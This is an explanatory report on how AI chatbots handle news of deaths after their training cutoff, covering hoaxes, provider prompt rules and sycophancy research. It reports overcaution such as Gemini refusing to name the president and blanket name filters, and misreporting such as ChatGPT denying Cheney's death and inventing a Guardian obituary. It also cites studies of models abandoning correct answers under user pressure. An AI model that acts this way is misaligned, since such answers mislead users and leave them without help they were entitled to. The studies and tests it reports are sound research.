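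DuckDuckGo's AI products use models from other companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and small versions of GPT-5.4, though the reports do not identify the one that wrote this answer. Haiku 4.5's knowledge is reliable only up to early 2025, so it could not have ruled out a death in June 2026 from memory. Its training could still have given it reasons for doubt, since rabies is extremely rare in people in the United States and every major news site would lead with the death of a sitting president within minutes.

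Eighteen days after the supposed death, Search Assist was citing one obscure site. If the story were true, a search would almost certainly have found thousands of other reports, so their absence was much stronger evidence against the story than the article was for it. The query that produced the false answer, "when did trump die of rabies", probably made their absence harder to notice, because it presupposed the death.

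DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist. The company corrected the result and planned further updates. Correcting one answer stops the spread of that story, but a hoax about another politician would need its own correction unless the system gets better at recognising false pages.

### False stories put to chatbots

The rabies answer was an extreme failure, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, gives a better idea of how current products handle false news. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed it was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July, NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with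 web access.

On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, assessed it accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots corrected the premise.

The AI summaries in search engines did worse than the chatbots. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's came in between. The summaries failed to challenge a story more often than ordinary search results did. The chatbots failed less often than ordinary results, even though NPR graded those results leniently. It counted a page of links as a failure only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood.

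In an error similar to the WKNA49 case, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a fake *Le Point* video that pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its response that it had found no official confirmation.

The quality of the available pages also mattered. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is usually the case in the first hour of a death hoax, before fact-checkers have written anything.

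Google objected that the questions were rare in normal use and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links. The first objection is fair as a point about how often users see false stories, but less relevant to what happens when they ask about one. The test also included only 15 stories, so one difficult story could noticeably change a chatbot's score.

Every story in the test was false, which is its greatest limitation for judging death reports. A chatbot that dismissed all surprising news as misinformation would have scored perfectly. The same kind of disbelief led Grok to reply that Kirk was fine.

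### Why trusting search results is not enough

Telling a model to accept whatever its search finds would address doubts like Gemini's. It would have prevented the denials of Kirk's death once news sites had confirmed it, but it would also have led to the rabies answer.

The harm such a rule does depends on how many of the reports a model finds are false. Suppose it finds 1,000 death reports, of which 20 are false, and each false denial counts as one unit of harm and each false announcement as 20. Accepting every report produces 20 false announcements, or 400 units of harm. Denying every death the model can't recall from training produces 980 false denials, or 980 units. A model that accepts 95% of the true reports and 20% of the false ones makes 49 false denials and four false announcements, or 129 units.

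The right-hand column of this table repeats the calculation with 500 false reports.

| Rule | Harm if 2% of reports are false | Harm if 50% of reports are false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every report | 400 | 10,000 |
| Deny every death the model can't remember | 980 | 500 |
| Judge each report, with the accuracy above | 129 | 2,025 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why no fixed level of trust works. Even imperfect judgement is the best of the three rules when false reports are rare, but it does more harm than denying everything when half the reports are false, because it still accepts 100 false announcements.

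The share of false reports also changes with the question. "What day did Dick Cheney die?" brings up mostly true reports, while "when did trump die of rabies" brings up almost nothing but a hoax. The share can change within days as well. In late August 2025, Trump went six days without public events, and rumours spread that he had died. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, reports that one post about his absence drew 33.9 million views and that searches for "is Trump dead" peaked early on 30 August. A model that disbelieved viral reports of a political figure's death was right that weekend but wrong eleven days later, when Kirk died.

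The rumour of Trump's death relied on a gap in his schedule, whereas Kirk's death was supported by authentic video, official confirmation and reports from several news organisations. A model can distinguish such cases by checking whether the outlets that would cover a real death have reported it. This works best for famous people, once the news has had time to appear. For someone as obscure as the retired scientist, the only report may be a local notice, which a hoaxer could also write.

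## Rules about real people and events after the cutoff

A model that can't tell whether a report of a recent death is genuine still has to answer, and its provider's rules affect what it writes. Such a report can fall under both the rules that protect real people and the rules about events after the cutoff.

### Four possible answers

Suppose a user tells a model without search that a former minister, aged 84, died last week. The model can respond in four ways.

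| Response | Example | If he has died | If he is alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert | "He died last week." | Correct, but only because the user was | False announcement |
| Deny | "He is alive." | False denial | Correct, but by luck |
| Decline | "I can't discuss this person." | The user learns nothing | The user learns nothing |
| Say that it can't check | "My information ends before last week, so I can't check this." | Accurate, and the user knows to look elsewhere | Accurate, and the user knows to look elsewhere |

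Without search, the last response is usually the best one, but many readers will take "I have no record of his death" as a sign that he is alive, even though the statement is true whether or not he has died. Saying when the model's information ends shows them why the missing record isn't evidence either way.

Declining may look similar, but it has a different cause. A model that declines because of who the person is will still decline when its context contains a dozen good reports.

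### Anthropic's rule for events after the cutoff

Anthropic's published prompts are the best record of how a company asks for the fourth response. In the November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tells the model it "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after May 2025 that it can't verify without search. The February version is longer and differs slightly.

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
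|---|---|---|
| Claims about events after May 2025 | Avoid agreeing with or denying them, since Claude can't verify them if search is off | Neither confirm nor deny those that Claude can't verify without search |
| Facts recalled from training | Say so unless "absolutely certain" that they are true and relevant | Say so if not certain |
| Current officeholders | Give the latest information, say it may be outdated and point to search | The same |

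The February rule covers every claim about events after the cutoff and gives the lack of search only as a reason. A model following it could therefore stay neutral even after a search confirmed a death. The newer wording makes the lack of search a condition of the rule. Anthropic has not published a test of whether the change affected Claude's answers, and Haiku 4.5's November prompt still has the older wording.

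Both versions also ask Claude to answer like "a highly informed individual in May 2025" talking to someone from the present. Such a person would expect a visitor from December 2026 to have more recent news. She would also realise that, by the life table used earlier, a man who was 84 when her information ended had a 12.5% chance of having died since. If the visitor said he had died, she would probably believe it, so the comparison supports more than neutrality.

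The rule applies equally whether the person reported dead was 84 or 31, and whether the user simply states that the person died or pastes a news agency report. Claude can't verify the statement or the report without search. But the rule limits only what Claude confirms or denies, so Claude could follow it and still say that the pasted report looks credible.

The rule forbids the answer Abernathy got from ChatGPT. A Claude model that flatly denies a death after its cutoff is breaking its instructions, and this seems to happen. After Leo denied that Charlie Kirk had been killed, Brave's team reproduced the denial in Claude's own chat. If that chat's prompt included some version of the rule, as Haiku 4.5's does, the rule didn't prevent the denial.

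Many conversations with Claude take place without the rule. According to Anthropic, updates to the published prompts do not apply to its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, so developers who want the rule have to write it themselves. In Anthropic's own apps, switching on a feature adds instructions. According to a reply Willison got from Fable 5.1, these include guidelines on web search and citations, which Anthropic leaves out of the published prompt. The search-first rule in the extracted Opus 4.7 prompt may be one of them. The published prompt therefore covers what Claude should do about a death when it can't search, but doesn't include the full instructions for when it can.

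### Rules about public figures

The same published prompts include an instruction for Claude to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures. That rule could interfere with a request for a eulogy. If Claude's training data describes the person as living, Claude may take the request as fiction about a death that never happened, and declining would imply that the person is alive. This is a guess from the prompts' wording, and no one has published a test of it.

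Other rules favour plain answers. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) limits refusals to cases where helping would create a concrete, specific risk of serious harm. An ordinary question about a death does not create such a risk. The prompt also requires Claude to treat politicians of all parties alike and to state settled facts plainly. A politician's death is a settled fact once several news organisations have independently confirmed it, even if the politician was divisive.

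### Facts written into the prompt

Anthropic also corrects some errors by writing the facts into the prompt. The November 2026 prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 still include a note that Donald Trump is president and took office on 20 January 2025. Neither model should have needed the note, because that date is before their reliable cutoffs. But Willison explains that without it Claude would deny that Trump was president, partly because of its cutoff and partly because it had learned of Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election.

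A true claim about 2024 closely resembled a false claim about 2020 that had been debunked many times in the training data. The same could happen with a celebrity who really dies after several death hoaxes.

Anthropic dropped the note in April 2026 with Opus 4.7, whose reliable cutoff is January 2026. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) doesn't include it either. These models' training data covers at least a year of Trump's second term, so it includes far more text that calls him president.

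The other inserted fact is about Anthropic. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported the return of Fable 5 the next day.

The notice in Haiku 4.5's prompt gives these dates and tells Claude to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and not to deny the suspension. Willison (2026) quoted the same notice from Opus 5's prompt in August and says it is meant to prevent incorrect answers.

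Without the notice, the general rule would require Claude to neither confirm nor deny something its own developer had done. Opus 4.6's prompt, updated on the same day as Haiku 4.5's, has no such notice. If both models follow their prompts with search off, Haiku 4.5 will confirm the suspension, and Opus 4.6 will say it can't check.

### Why a list of deaths would not work

The suspension notice would be a good template for a notice about a death. It includes dates, a link to a statement, and a warning that the situation may have changed. But it is 138 words long, and a provider can't write one for everybody who dies.

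Even a bare list of recent deaths would be too long for Haiku 4.5 to read at once. A line such as "Dick Cheney died on 3 November 2025" takes about 12 tokens. If 10,000 people whom users might ask about die each year, the list would need about 18,000 lines to cover the 22 months since the model's reliable cutoff. That is roughly 220,000 tokens, and the model's limit is 200,000.

A shorter list would fit but could mislead. If it named 500 famous people who had died, a model might take a missing name as evidence that the person was alive, even if that person was too obscure to be listed.

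A mistake in the list would also reach everyone who asked about that person. For example, an editor who trusted the Pro Football Hall of Fame's mistaken November 2025 announcement that Lem Barney had died would have added him to the list, and the model would then have reported his death. A model might repeat such an entry even if it had evidence against it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, went along more often than recent Claude models with system prompts asking it to assert claims it knew to be false.

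### When the stated cutoff is wrong

A rule about events after the cutoff works badly if the model has the wrong cutoff date. In *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5.4 cited its system prompt for a June 2024 cutoff and declined to "state reliably" anything later. Another user got news from as late as June 2025 without search. Pope Francis died in April 2025, so GPT-5.4 may have learned of his death in training and still have declined to confirm it.

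In *Stealth Model Swap?*, a user who got the same June 2024 date from GPT-5.5 suspected that OpenAI was secretly substituting another model. A wrong date in the prompt is a simpler explanation.

One version of Grok's prompt states that its knowledge is "continuously updated" and has no strict cutoff, although xAI gives November 2024 as Grok 4's cutoff. A model that takes this literally has a reason to think that a death it can't recall did not happen. Stating a cutoff later than the real one also encourages such denials, and stating one that is too early causes needless hedging.

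### What OpenAI, Google and xAI publish

OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's formal framework for how its models should behave, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The *Model Spec* gives "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of a mistake a model might make while carrying out a task. The remedies include expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

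The first version of the Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. By that ranking, declining to answer is better than denying a real death but worse than saying that one news agency has reported it and the model has found no second source.

According to its release notes, OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". The difference between false and unsupported matters for questions about deaths. If a user asks what day a woman died and the model learned in training that she was alive, the premise is unsupported until the model finds a report. ChatGPT treated such a premise as false when Abernathy asked about Cheney.

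The 2025 Model Spec also gives search results no authority by default, so the model isn't bound by instructions on a web page. This rule doesn't make the page poor evidence that someone has died.

Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app warn against factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. To prevent political errors, Google has also restricted what Gemini will answer about elections and political figures. TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that Gemini sometimes refused to name the US president and vice president, and once called Trump the "former president". Google said it was working on a correction. The restriction that blocked those names could also block news of a politician's death.

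xAI publishes Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In May 2025 its prompt for replies on X told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Four months later Grok dismissed mainstream reports of Kirk's death. xAI changed its prompts several times in between, so the instruction may no longer have been in use.

The published version isn't always reliable either. In July 2025 xAI blamed a line in Grok's prompt for a series of antisemitic posts, and Willison found that the line had never appeared in the published prompts, which xAI was updating by hand.

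### Living people described falsely

Developers have good reason to be careful about real people. In March 2023 the privacy expert Alexander Hanff wrote in *The Register*, a technology news site, about asking ChatGPT who he was. Much of its answer was right, but it added that he had died in 2019, aged 48. When he asked for evidence, ChatGPT claimed that the *Guardian* had published an obituary and gave a link to a page that didn't exist. Hanff worried about what might happen if an employer or lender relied on such an answer.

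Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, found that ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The story did include his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

The complaint relied on Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which also applies in Norway. The article requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. noyb argued that a disclaimer about possible mistakes doesn't satisfy that requirement. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust its model.

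By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT could look people up on the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model.

A rule about events after the cutoff would not have prevented either error. ChatGPT made up both stories. No news report had misled it, and it dated Hanff's death to 2019, well within the period its training data covered. Fable 5.1's prompt has a more relevant rule, under which Claude should say so when it states a name, fact or web address that it can't verify, and should not guess if it has no real basis for one. With such a rule, a provider could forbid invented obituaries without making its model doubt real ones that it finds in a search.

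OpenAI has also used a much cruder protection. In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT stopped responding when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely said that he had been imprisoned for bribery. Such a filter stops false stories about Hood, but it would also block a true obituary of him and answers about anyone else with the same name.

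The GDPR encourages caution about reporting a death, but not about describing a dead person as alive. Someone like Hanff, whom a model falsely reported dead, can use its accuracy rule. The GDPR does not cover the dead, so the rule does not apply when a model describes a dead person as alive, even if the error upsets the family. Individual countries may add their own rules.

### The cost of refusing

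NewsGuard's yearly comparison shows that caution can reduce one kind of error but leave users without answers. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false news stories in August 2024 and again, with newer stories, in August 2025.

| Response to a false story | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |

The chatbots stopped refusing to answer, but the share of responses that repeated falsehoods rose more than the share that debunked them. NewsGuard linked the change to web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but also exposed them to unreliable pages. On these figures, the 2024 results were better overall if repeating a false story is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as refusing to answer.

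That comparison reverses when most stories are true. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 death reports are false. If a refusal counts as one unit of harm and a false announcement as 20, chatbots that refused 31% of all the reports and repeated 18% of the false ones would cause 382 units of harm. Chatbots that refused none and repeated 35% of the false ones would cause 140. The calculation assumes that chatbots refuse true and false reports equally often, which NewsGuard couldn't measure because all its stories were false.

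Outright refusals have since been rare in other tests. In the EBU and BBC study, assistants refused about 0.5% of questions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless requests in its tests on usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. None of these figures covers deaths separately or counts a vaguer failure, in which a model finds solid reports of a death but still writes that it can't confirm the news.

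### Whether safety training causes denials

Training a model to resist misinformation, or to be careful about real people, might plausibly make it deny real deaths, but there is no direct evidence for this. ChatGPT's explanation to Abernathy, which blamed viral posts and memes, isn't direct evidence because a model can produce a reasonable account of its mistake without access to the cause.

In the closest experiment, Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training made some models rely less on memory and others more, but post-training includes much besides safety. The published rules don't support the safety explanation either, since Anthropic instructs Claude not to deny claims it can't check. Grok, which xAI promotes as less restricted than its rivals, still produced some of the most striking denials of Kirk's death.

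A proper test would compare copies of one model trained with and without the safety material, using true and invented reports of deaths after the cutoff. It would also include reports of equally surprising events that harm nobody, such as resignations. If the safety material made the model reject more true reports of deaths but not of resignations, caution about real people would be a likely cause. If the model rejected more true reports of both, a general suspicion of surprising news would be a more likely cause.

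## Why the answer changes within a conversation

A chatbot's standing instructions usually stay the same throughout a conversation, but its answers can still change. ChatGPT gave Gary Abernathy three wrong replies about Dick Cheney's death and then a correct one. Abernathy published the whole transcript, so readers can compare each reply with the evidence ChatGPT had at that point.

### Four replies about Dick Cheney

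Abernathy wrote to ChatGPT at about 11 a.m. on 5 November 2025, more than 24 hours after news outlets began reporting Cheney's death. Abernathy was about 99% sure that Cheney had died on Monday and only wanted to check the day. ChatGPT replied that Cheney "has not died" and gave his date of birth.

The version of ChatGPT that Wired tested two months later had a training cutoff of September 2024. If Abernathy's version had the same cutoff, the gap was 14 months. Cheney was 83 at that cutoff, so the earlier figures for a man of 84 are close enough. By those figures, the chance that he had died was 10% before accounting for the question and 84% after.

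Abernathy answered "Wrong lol", which was only weak evidence that Cheney had died. Someone who had asked that question would probably object to the denial whether Cheney was dead or they had fallen for a hoax. ChatGPT then blamed "viral posts and memes" without citing any, and dismissed the reports before seeing one, saying that anything Abernathy had seen was "almost certainly satire, a misinterpreted obituary, or misinformation".

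The user then sent a link to a *New York Times* story. ChatGPT reported an internal error in opening the page and said there was no credible evidence of the death. A page that fails to open is almost no evidence either way, since a paywall can block a true story as easily as a false one. The link's address was better evidence because it contained the newspaper's domain, the date 4 November 2025 and the words "dick-cheney-dead". In the same reply, ChatGPT offered to check major news outlets, which suggests it had not yet done so. If so, it had no basis for saying what they had reported.

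After a second link, to a Newsweek article, ChatGPT accepted the death and gave the correct date. It cited Reuters, *People* and AP.

The table shows how the evidence changes during the conversation. It assumes that "Wrong lol" was twice as likely if Cheney was dead than if he was alive, and the *Times* link 20 times as likely. Both numbers are guesses, but no plausible values would justify a flat denial.

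| New evidence | Chance that Cheney was dead | A calibrated reply |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 84% | Search, or say that he may have died since the training cutoff |
| "Wrong lol" | 91% | Search, and don't blame a hoax without a source |
| The *Times* link | 99.5% | Say that the page didn't open but its address points to a report of his death, then search for others |
| Reports from Reuters and AP | Over 99.99% | Give the date and sources, and withdraw the earlier denials |

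The transcript does not show when a search ran. One almost certainly ran before the last reply, because that reply cited three sources Abernathy had not supplied. The earlier replies have no citations, but a chatbot can search without citing anything, or search and find nothing useful. The internal error may have been a real fault or an invented excuse. The Newsweek page may have opened, or the second link may simply have prompted a search. The last reply began "You're absolutely right", as it might if the model were merely giving in, but the citations make it more likely that the model changed its answer because of new evidence.

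### Six causes of a reversal

A change of answer can have at least six causes, and several can act at once.

| Cause | Example | Is the reversal right? |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | A search finds a news agency's report of the death | Yes, if the change fits the strength of the evidence |
| User pressure | The user insists that the person is alive but gives no source | No |
| A search on only some turns | The model reports a death it found, then answers the next question from training | Only when the model moves towards what the search found |
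| Random variation | The model gives a different answer to the same question | No |
| Lost evidence | Software shortens a long conversation and drops the obituary | No |
| A change of model | A model with a later cutoff takes over | Only if the new model has better evidence |

A model can switch to the correct answer for a bad reason. If ChatGPT had given in to "Wrong lol", Abernathy would have got the right answer, but a model that gives in to insistence would also confirm a hoax for a user who insisted on it. Giving in is also predictable, so it violates the martingale property described earlier.

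The direction of the change also matters. A model can correctly change its answer from "alive" to "dead" because the person has just died, even if its first answer was right at the time. Changing from "dead" to "alive" is right only if the earlier report was false or about someone else, so a model should need a specific correction before making that change, such as the interview with Lem Barney's son.

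Chatbots usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, favoring the more probable, so their answers can vary. This randomness may partly explain why Grok's replies about Charlie Kirk, which were in separate threads, contradicted each other. It probably matters less within a single conversation, because the model's previous answer is in the context and makes the same answer more likely.

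### How often models give in

Researchers have studied user pressure more than any of the other causes. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer questions from seven sets, then challenged each answer with one of five short messages that contained no evidence. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. It fell by 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and by 23 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

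GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

Those models are now obsolete, and simply asking "Are you sure?" has less effect in some newer tests. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the question changed 4–11% of answers, while pressing a false claim on the models changed 15–34%. The tasks differ from those used in 2023, so the drop from 46% does not measure progress.

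Whether an objection names an answer can matter as much as its tone. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found that small models adopted the user's answer 14 to 50 percentage points more often when the objection named it. The question of whether someone is alive has only two answers, so telling a model it is wrong implies the other one. An objection that names no answer may therefore sway a model more on that question than on one with four options.

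Gupta and colleagues also sampled each reply 20 times. If a model gives in on one try in five, a test that records only its most likely reply will miss this, but thousands of users would still see it happen.

In two tests from September 2026, an AI model plays the user, so that each objection responds to the last answer. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) gave eight current models five user messages per conversation and scored each conversation against a set of rules. On average, the models broke the rule against yielding to pressure in 33% of the 390 conversations about sycophancy. They never broke the rule that requires a change of position when the user supplies good evidence, so the test did not reproduce a failure like ChatGPT's resistance over Cheney. The 33% probably overstates how often models yield in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each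 scenario and preferred one on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed.

In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user argue for a false belief for up to 25 turns. The user never conceded and had to find a new argument each time. The researchers counted a conversation as collapsed only when the model asserted the false belief as its own, without qualification. The table shows the share of 100 conversations of each kind that had collapsed by the fifth and the 25th turn.

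| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2–8% of questions that a model got wrong at the start. Few real users argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are closer to ordinary use. Tang and colleagues suggest that the models resisted stereotypes better because developers train them to reject stereotypes but not to defend a plain fact against a persistent user. If so, little would stop a user from talking a model out of a correct report of a death.

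Random variation was not the main cause of these collapses. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 25-turn rate stayed between 91% and 93% across different randomness settings.

When models gave in to a false claim and their reasoning was readable, it still contained the correct fact in 83% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek and 50% for Claude, so ignorance was not the main cause. In one conversation about whether stoplights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a correction, but its reply left the correction out. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer as the most common failure under pressure in strong reasoning models.

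Emotional appeals seemed especially effective. The models' position weakened on 44% of the turns that used one, compared with 22% of the turns that used plain disagreement. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so it may have made emotional appeals when a model's position was already weakening. Still, someone who cannot accept a death is likely to make this kind of appeal.

### How one model can be stubborn and easily swayed

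ChatGPT resisted Abernathy for three replies, while the models in these tests often gave up correct answers, but one model can do both. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then told Gemma a second model's answer and how often that model was right. The researchers had invented the second model so that they could set its answer and accuracy. In half of the trials, they hid Gemma's first answer from it.

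When the advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, the model changed its answer 85% of the time if the first answer was hidden, but only 39% of the time if it was visible. With its first answer visible and no advice, it never changed its answer, and its confidence was on average 21 percentage points too high. But when the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount.

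Suppose a model is 80% sure of an answer, and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep the answer. If its confidence instead falls 2.6 times as far, to 37%, it switches. When the model can see its first answer, its confidence falls about twice as far as it should, which would take it to 46%, but the 21 points of extra confidence raise it to 67%, so it keeps the answer. These are averages applied to a single case, but they show how the same model can overreact to criticism and still look stubborn.

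Kumaran and colleagues also found both effects in GPT-4o. These effects may explain part of the Cheney exchange, since ChatGPT's first denial was still in the context when it produced the next two. However, the experiment did not involve news, and a failure to search would explain those denials just as well.

ChatGPT's certainty was a poor guide to whether it was right. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that a model's stated confidence reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer. The probabilities it assigns to possible answers track correctness better, but chat users rarely see them.

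Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether four small models would keep a right answer under pressure and correct a wrong one after reading a relevant note. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure, the share of right answers it gave up on one set of questions fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, by about 50 points. Both behaviours involved many of the same internal components, which may be why the training affected both.

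The same note also had less effect on the models' answers when it began "I think" than when it appeared as a reference note, with an average drop of 7 to 15 points depending on the model. It is reasonable to give a user's claim somewhat less weight, because users can be mistaken, but a model that can look up the claim should do that instead of disputing it.

Instructions to resist pressure can also make models overcorrect. In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) varied evidence and pressure separately in 36 scenarios to tell which had moved a model. In some settings, such an instruction made models move away from the user's view. Abernathy was right that Cheney had died, but a model that reacted this way would have denied it more firmly with every message.

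### Long conversations and new models

A model's answers can also drift when no user is arguing with it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after various activities. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its positions after ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions after reading long texts from the opposing side. Models that did their own web research on political subjects changed only 2–11% of their positions. These questions have no agreed answers, so a change was not necessarily a mistake, and answers about a well-sourced date of death should be harder to change.

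A model can lose that date more directly if the evidence for it is deleted. Software often shortens long conversations to save space. *TPBench* (2026) measures what happens when the deleted part includes a correction. In its dialogues, users replaced an earlier detail with a new one. When the researchers deleted the replacement, the share of answers that gave the old detail rose from 9% to 23% in one set of dialogues and from 6% to 29% in another. The model said it had no answer in at most 1.3% of cases.

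An obituary is the same kind of correction. If the software drops it, the model may again describe the person as living, and the user will see no sign that anything is missing. The risk could be greater than in *TPBench*, because the old information is in the model's parameters, where no software can delete it.

Arguments that the user has abandoned can also cause errors. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested eight models on tasks spread over several turns. Accuracy fell by 8.1 percentage points when the conversation included a change that someone proposed and then rejected, even though the task stayed the same. Neutral clarification alone lowered it by 4.4 points. A user who disputes a death and then accepts it leaves the same kind of abandoned argument in the conversation.

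The model may also change partway through a conversation, because the user picks another one or the provider switches models. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested every pairing of nine models, with one model writing the early answers and the other writing the last. On questions about a passage that stayed in the context, 16 of the 72 switches changed the score by a statistically significant amount. The largest change was 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and some switches improved the score.

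Khraishi and colleagues attribute part of the effect to new models sticking to their predecessor's answers instead of rereading the passage. If Claude Haiku 4.5 denies Cheney's death and the user switches to Fable 5.1, which can probably recall the death, Fable 5.1 may still repeat the denial because it remains in the context.

### Recording what a search found

One remedy is for the software to save a short record once a search has settled whether the person has died. For Cheney, it could read "died 3 November 2025; reported by Reuters and AP; retrieved 5 November 2025". If the software added this record to the context on every later turn, the finding would still be available after the conversation was shortened or the model was changed.

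The record should separate what the user asserts from what the system retrieved. "Wrong lol" would go under the user's claims, and so would the *Times* link until the system opened it. A user's claim can still be good evidence, as it would be if Alexander Hanff, whom ChatGPT falsely reported dead, said he was alive. But the system should search again before changing its answer based on such a claim.

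The model should then reopen the question only for something new, such as a correction, another source or a sign that the report is about someone else with the same name. Repeating an objection would not count. A finding that someone is alive should be more provisional, because the person could die at any time. The model should record the date of the latest evidence with that finding and search again when the user returns to the subject.

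No one has published a test of this design on death reports. The closest evidence is *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), which tested seven older open models on two sets of 500 questions. A simulated user pressed a wrong answer over several turns, and Shnaidman then tried different ways to reverse the resulting drop in performance. The table shows how many of the 14 model and question-set combinations returned almost exactly to their original level.

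| Repair | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| The user says the earlier claim was wrong | 2 of 14 |
| The model checks its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaces the argument | 11 of 14 |
| The software rebuilds the context from the facts of the task | 12 of 14 |
| The software removes every turn containing pressure | 14 of 14 |

Withdrawing the claim rarely restored accuracy fully while the argument stayed in the context, although simply asking the model to ignore the argument often weakened its effect. Adding trusted evidence worked much better, even with the argument still there, giving 93% accuracy compared with 37% when the user only asked the model to ignore the earlier pressure. Shnaidman took the evidence from the answer key, so 93% is the accuracy a perfect source could achieve. A record based on a real search would sometimes be wrong.

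A written warning takes less work than a record, but results are mixed. *MemAdapter* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to treat remembered statements as context about what someone discussed, "not as evidence for any particular answer". *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested a cautionary instruction on Qwen3-8B, a small model. Average accuracy rose from 35.0% to 36.6% when the model had the full dialogue, but fell from 31.1% to 28.6% when it relied on a memory tool. Asking "Are you sure?" often made models repeat an answer based on outdated or misleading memories.

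Larger models respond better to instructions. In the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, a prompt that put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's rate of sycophantic conversations from 27.4% to 3.1%. But the share of conversations in which it handled the user's feelings badly rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, which matters when the user may be grieving. A second prompt, which also asked for proportionate warmth, reduced sycophancy to 8.2% without that rise. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

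A record can also contain a mistake, such as the false report of Lem Barney's death. The model should reconsider that record as soon as it sees the interview with his son, but not because a user objects for the tenth time without evidence.

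## Methods for making models update reliably

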